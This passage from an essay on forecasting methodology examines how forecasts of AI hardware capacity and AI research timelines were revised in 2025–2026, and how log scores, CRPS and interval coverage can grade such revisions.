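Nesov had already changed his mind substantially before that post. In earlier comments, mostly from 2025, he wrote that Nvidia's systems probably couldn't serve a model with 30 trillion total parameters efficiently until about 2029, or perhaps late 2028. He thought Google's TPUs could by late 2026 or early 2027. He was correcting a reader who had summarized his figure as 30 trillion *active* parameters, which at 30x sparsity would mean a model 30 times larger. By mid-2026 he expected four Rubin racks to serve up to 83 trillion parameters in 2027.

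The table below separates the effect of new specifications on this change from the effect of a new method. In Nesov's earlier estimates, the weights fill about half the memory of a single rack. He thought using a few racks would be fine, but he had no formula for how many. The 2026 post derives the number from memory bandwidth and a target speed. The middle column applies that formula to the specifications Nvidia announced in March 2025, a calculation Nesov doesn't make. All figures are in trillions of FP4 parameters.

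| System | Earlier estimate | 2026 method, March 2025 specifications | 2026 method and specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 72 packages | About 20 | 41 | 83 |
| Rubin Ultra, 144 packages | About 160 | 147 | 442 |

The new method doubled the ceiling for Rubin, and the faster memory doubled it again. The method made almost no difference for Rubin Ultra, whose increase comes from Nesov's assumption that the memory will be nearly twice as fast as Nvidia's 2025 figures implied. Nvidia hasn't confirmed that speed, so the Rubin Ultra figure is the more likely of the two to be revised down.

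The 30-trillion claim changed because the method changed. By the new formula, Rubin could have served 41 trillion parameters even with its slower 2025 memory, so the revision didn't require any news about the chip. Nesov also became more optimistic about deployment. He had expected companies to finish only a fraction of their Kyber racks in 2028 and most in 2029, as with the GB200, which came out in 2024 but reached gigawatt scale only in 2026. His later post allows about one year between a system's release and its wide availability.

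His picture of the 2028 model changed too. An earlier worked example had 160 trillion total parameters (10 trillion active at 16x sparsity), trained with 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in FP4 on 2 GW of Rubin. The 2026 post has 240 trillion total parameters, trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in FP8 on 3 GW of Blackwell. Less compute and a higher ratio of tokens to parameters would have reduced the active parameters to 3.7 trillion, but his new rule for scarce data raises that number by a factor of 2.1, and going from 16x to 30x sparsity nearly doubles the total. The larger model isn't evidence that hardware was improving faster than expected, because the estimate of training compute fell by three-quarters.

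Whenever the method changes, the forecaster should run the new method on the old inputs and publish the result between the old forecast and the new one.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026

The *AI 2027* team published dated revisions to its forecast in April, August and November 2026. The team forecasts AI abilities rather than hardware, but its revisions are a good model because readers can see what changed and why.

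In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their reasons included a new version of METR's time-horizon test, results for three new models, and a shorter estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his from 5.5 to 4.5.

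Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, more than a third of his total revision. He made the change because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, but Opus 4.6 was also one of the three new models in the trend, so it affected his forecast twice. This is double counting unless his impression included something the test had missed. Readers can notice the overlap because the update lists its reasons separately.

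In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue. The forecasts moved only slightly earlier. The authors also clarified that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Some of them had already been assuming this, although their documentation implied that they allowed for slowdowns. Comparing medians from before and after such a clarification can be misleading, because the question may have changed.

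In the August post, the AI Futures Project also regraded *AI 2027* and found that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65%. But it had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those about compute in late 2025, so the two grades aren't fully comparable. A single average also hides large differences between areas. Second Thoughts had objected to the 65% figure because, by the project's own estimate, AI's acceleration of software research was at only 17% of the predicted level, while revenue was at 80%. A hardware forecaster should therefore publish separate errors for power, chips, utilization and model size.

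The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They noted that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of at least that much speed-up by November. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, able to replace a company's entire human research staff, would arrive before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

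Lifland and colleagues used a method that is also useful for hardware. They kept their simulation but discarded every trial that didn't match the new estimate. The remaining trials had a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Requiring the trials to match an estimate for May 2026 as well made the date later, because it ruled out many of the fastest paths. A forecaster with a Monte Carlo simulation of fleets and racks can do the same when, say, Epoch AI publishes a new estimate of a company's computing power. But if fewer than 4% of 10,000 trials match, fewer than 400 remain, all from a part of the distribution that nobody expected to need, and the model is probably wrong somewhere. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in theirs but reached no strong conclusion.

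Others disagreed about whether the November revision was the right size. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI completing much shorter tasks than such forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks the revision's direction is right but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, while others are making updates they should have made months earlier.

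### Signs of overreaction and underreaction

The best evidence on how good forecasters revise comes from a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 400,000 of its probability forecasts on almost 500 questions. It compared each person's accuracy with how often they revised, how large their revisions were, and how often they confirmed an earlier forecast.

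The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. The less skilled tended either to confirm their first judgment or to make rare, large changes. Those who made small revisions owed much of their advantage to better initial forecasts, which needed less correction, so splitting one justified large revision into ten small ones wouldn't make anyone more accurate. The comparison is also mostly between different people. Hardware questions run for years and depend on a few large announcements, so the benefit of frequent checking is the part of the result most likely to apply to them.

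A forecaster can test a record of revisions for overreaction. Suppose a yes-or-no forecast starts at probability *p* and ends at 0 or 1 when the question resolves. If the forecaster has reacted correctly to the evidence, the squared changes along the way should add up, on average, to

*p* × (1 − *p*).

If a forecaster revises well, the squared changes in a forecast that starts at 60% should add up to 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, on average. Suppose the forecast goes from 60% to 27%, back to 60%, down to 20% and then to 0. The squares add up to 0.42. One question is too few to judge by, but if the total is well above the expected value across dozens of questions, the forecaster is overreacting to news and then reversing the revisions. A total well below it means the forecaster is reacting too little or started with forecasts that were not confident enough.

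The direction of revisions can also suggest whether a forecaster is reacting too slowly. If a forecaster can predict which way the next revision will go, the current forecast should already have moved that way. All three of the AI Futures Project's 2026 revisions made its dates earlier, but this is weak evidence of slow reaction, because three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time if earlier and later were equally likely each time.

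If a forecaster counts one leak several times, the probability keeps moving for a few days after the first report, even though no one has observed anything new, and ends up close to 0 or 100%. The forecaster can prevent this by adding a column to the log for the original observer and allowing only one likelihood ratio for each observation. The same problem can arise inside the model. The illustrative arrival branches for eight linked Kyber racks already reflect the July report, so updating them on that report would count it twice.

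Revising a forecast can make it wider. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should reduce uncertainty on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow if progress turned out slower than expected, because the remaining probability would then spread over more years. Similarly, each missed date for the Kyber rack makes its arrival harder to predict.

### Scoring rules

A score should reward forecasters for stating what they really believe. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. The logarithmic score is the simplest:

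log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gave 100% to the right answer scores zero. If Kyber isn't available in volume in 2028, the original 60% forecast scores −ln 0.4, or 0.92, and the revised 27% forecast scores −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If Kyber does arrive in time, the original forecast scores 0.51 and the revised one scores 1.31. The forecaster who counted the leak five times would score nearly zero in the first case but 6.5 in the second. If METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic is right, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model scores at least 3.2 on that question.

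For a quantity such as model size, the logarithmic score uses the probability density at the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution instead. If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most *x*, and *y* is the outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − 1(*x* ≥ *y*)]² d*x*,

where 1(*x* ≥ *y*) is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. For a forecast that consists of a single number, this is just the distance between that number and the outcome. That makes it possible to compare a point estimate like Nesov's with a full distribution. Since the errors in hardware forecasts are mostly factors, it is best to take logarithms of the quantities first.

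Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. About 80% of them should fall inside 80% intervals.

Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 240 trillion parameters for the largest model of 2028, one with a one-standard-deviation factor of 2 and the other with a factor of 1.3. The table scores both forecasts on natural logarithms for two possible outcomes.

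| | Wide forecast | Narrow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 80% interval | 99 to 583 trillion | 171 to 336 trillion |
| Outcome of 230 trillion: log score | 0.55 | −0.41 |
| Outcome of 230 trillion: CRPS | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Outcome of 120 trillion: log score | 1.05 | 3.07 |
| Outcome of 120 trillion: CRPS | 0.42 | 0.55 |

A log score can be negative here because a density can be greater than one. The narrow forecast scores better if the outcome is close to the median and worse if the outcome is half the median. Averaged over the two outcomes, the log score favors the wide forecast, with 0.80 against 1.33 for the narrow one, while the CRPS is almost tied, with 0.29 for the wide forecast and 0.30 for the narrow one. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the CRPS does, which suits a regulator who needs to know about extreme outcomes. The CRPS is better when errors matter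 in proportion to their size. A single estimate of 240 trillion would have a CRPS of 0.69 if the outcome were 120 trillion, which is worse than either distribution's score.

Coverage needs many questions to be informative. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with ten independent 80% intervals would still have six or fewer outcomes fall inside them 12% of the time. Nesov's series for 2026 to 2031 would provide less evidence than six independent forecasts, because one wrong assumption about data or sparsity would affect several years. Coverage is also easy to manipulate, since a forecaster could get exactly 80% by making eight of ten intervals absurdly wide and the other two absurdly narrow. It is useful alongside a proper score but can't replace one.

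A forecast that changes over time needs a score for every day it was in force. Suppose the Kyber forecast stood at 60% for 100 days and at 27% for the next 300, and the rack missed its date. The average log score, where lower is better, would be 0.47, compared with 0.92 for someone who stayed at 60% throughout. Scoring only the final forecast would give the same credit to someone who waited until the last day to move to 27%.

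### Conditional forecasts and questions that never resolve

When scoring a conditional forecast, the forecaster should score the probability of the condition separately. With the log score, the two scores add up to the score for a direct forecast of the combined outcome. In the earlier illustration, Feynman had a 60% chance of shipping in time, and a model of more than 500 trillion parameters had a 30% chance if it did. If Feynman ships in time and no such model appears, the scores are −ln 0.6 and −ln 0.7, which total 0.87, the same as for a direct forecast of 42% for that combination. The forecast for a late Feynman then gets no score, and a good score for the on-time forecast is not evidence that the late forecast was right.

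A forecaster can still score a date forecast when the question closes before the event happens. In the illustrative branches, Feynman had an 80% chance of shipping by the end of 2029. If it hasn't shipped by then, the log score is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, whether the chip is late or canceled. For the CRPS, the forecaster calculates the integral only up to the closing date.

If the named source never publishes the figure, the forecast can't be scored. The question should stay in the published record, marked as unresolved, with the reason. The forecaster can also calculate the best and worst scores the forecast could have received. For example, a 27% forecast would have scored either 0.31 or 1.31. Calculating the overall average once with each score shows how much the missing answer could matter.

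The number of unresolved questions should always appear next to the average score. Because of the gaps Costa found, a score that leaves out unresolved questions will mostly cover open models. If a source publishes only a range, the forecaster can score both ends and report both results.
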